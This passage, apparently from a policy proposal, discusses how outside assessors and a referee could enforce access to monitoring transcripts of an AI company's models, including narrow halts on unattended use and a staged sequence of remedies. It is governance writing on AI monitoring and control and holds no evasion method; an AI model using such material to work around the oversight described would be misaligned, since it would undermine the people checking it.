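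But an assessor who could halt a project would have great power over the company, and its rivals would have a reason to influence the assessor. The referee or a regulator should therefore decide whether to halt a project. The halt should also be narrow. Without the transcripts, nobody outside the project knows whether monitoring works, so the company would have to stop running the model unattended but could keep testing it in isolation.

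A company could use all three remedies in order. If it refused access, it would give its reasons in writing within two days, and the referee would rule within ten days. If it still refused, the assessor would publish a notice and the access software would switch off unattended use. The hardest case would be a model that is already defending the company's network, because switching it off might expose the weights to thieves. The referee could let the model continue that task under human supervision and block every new use.
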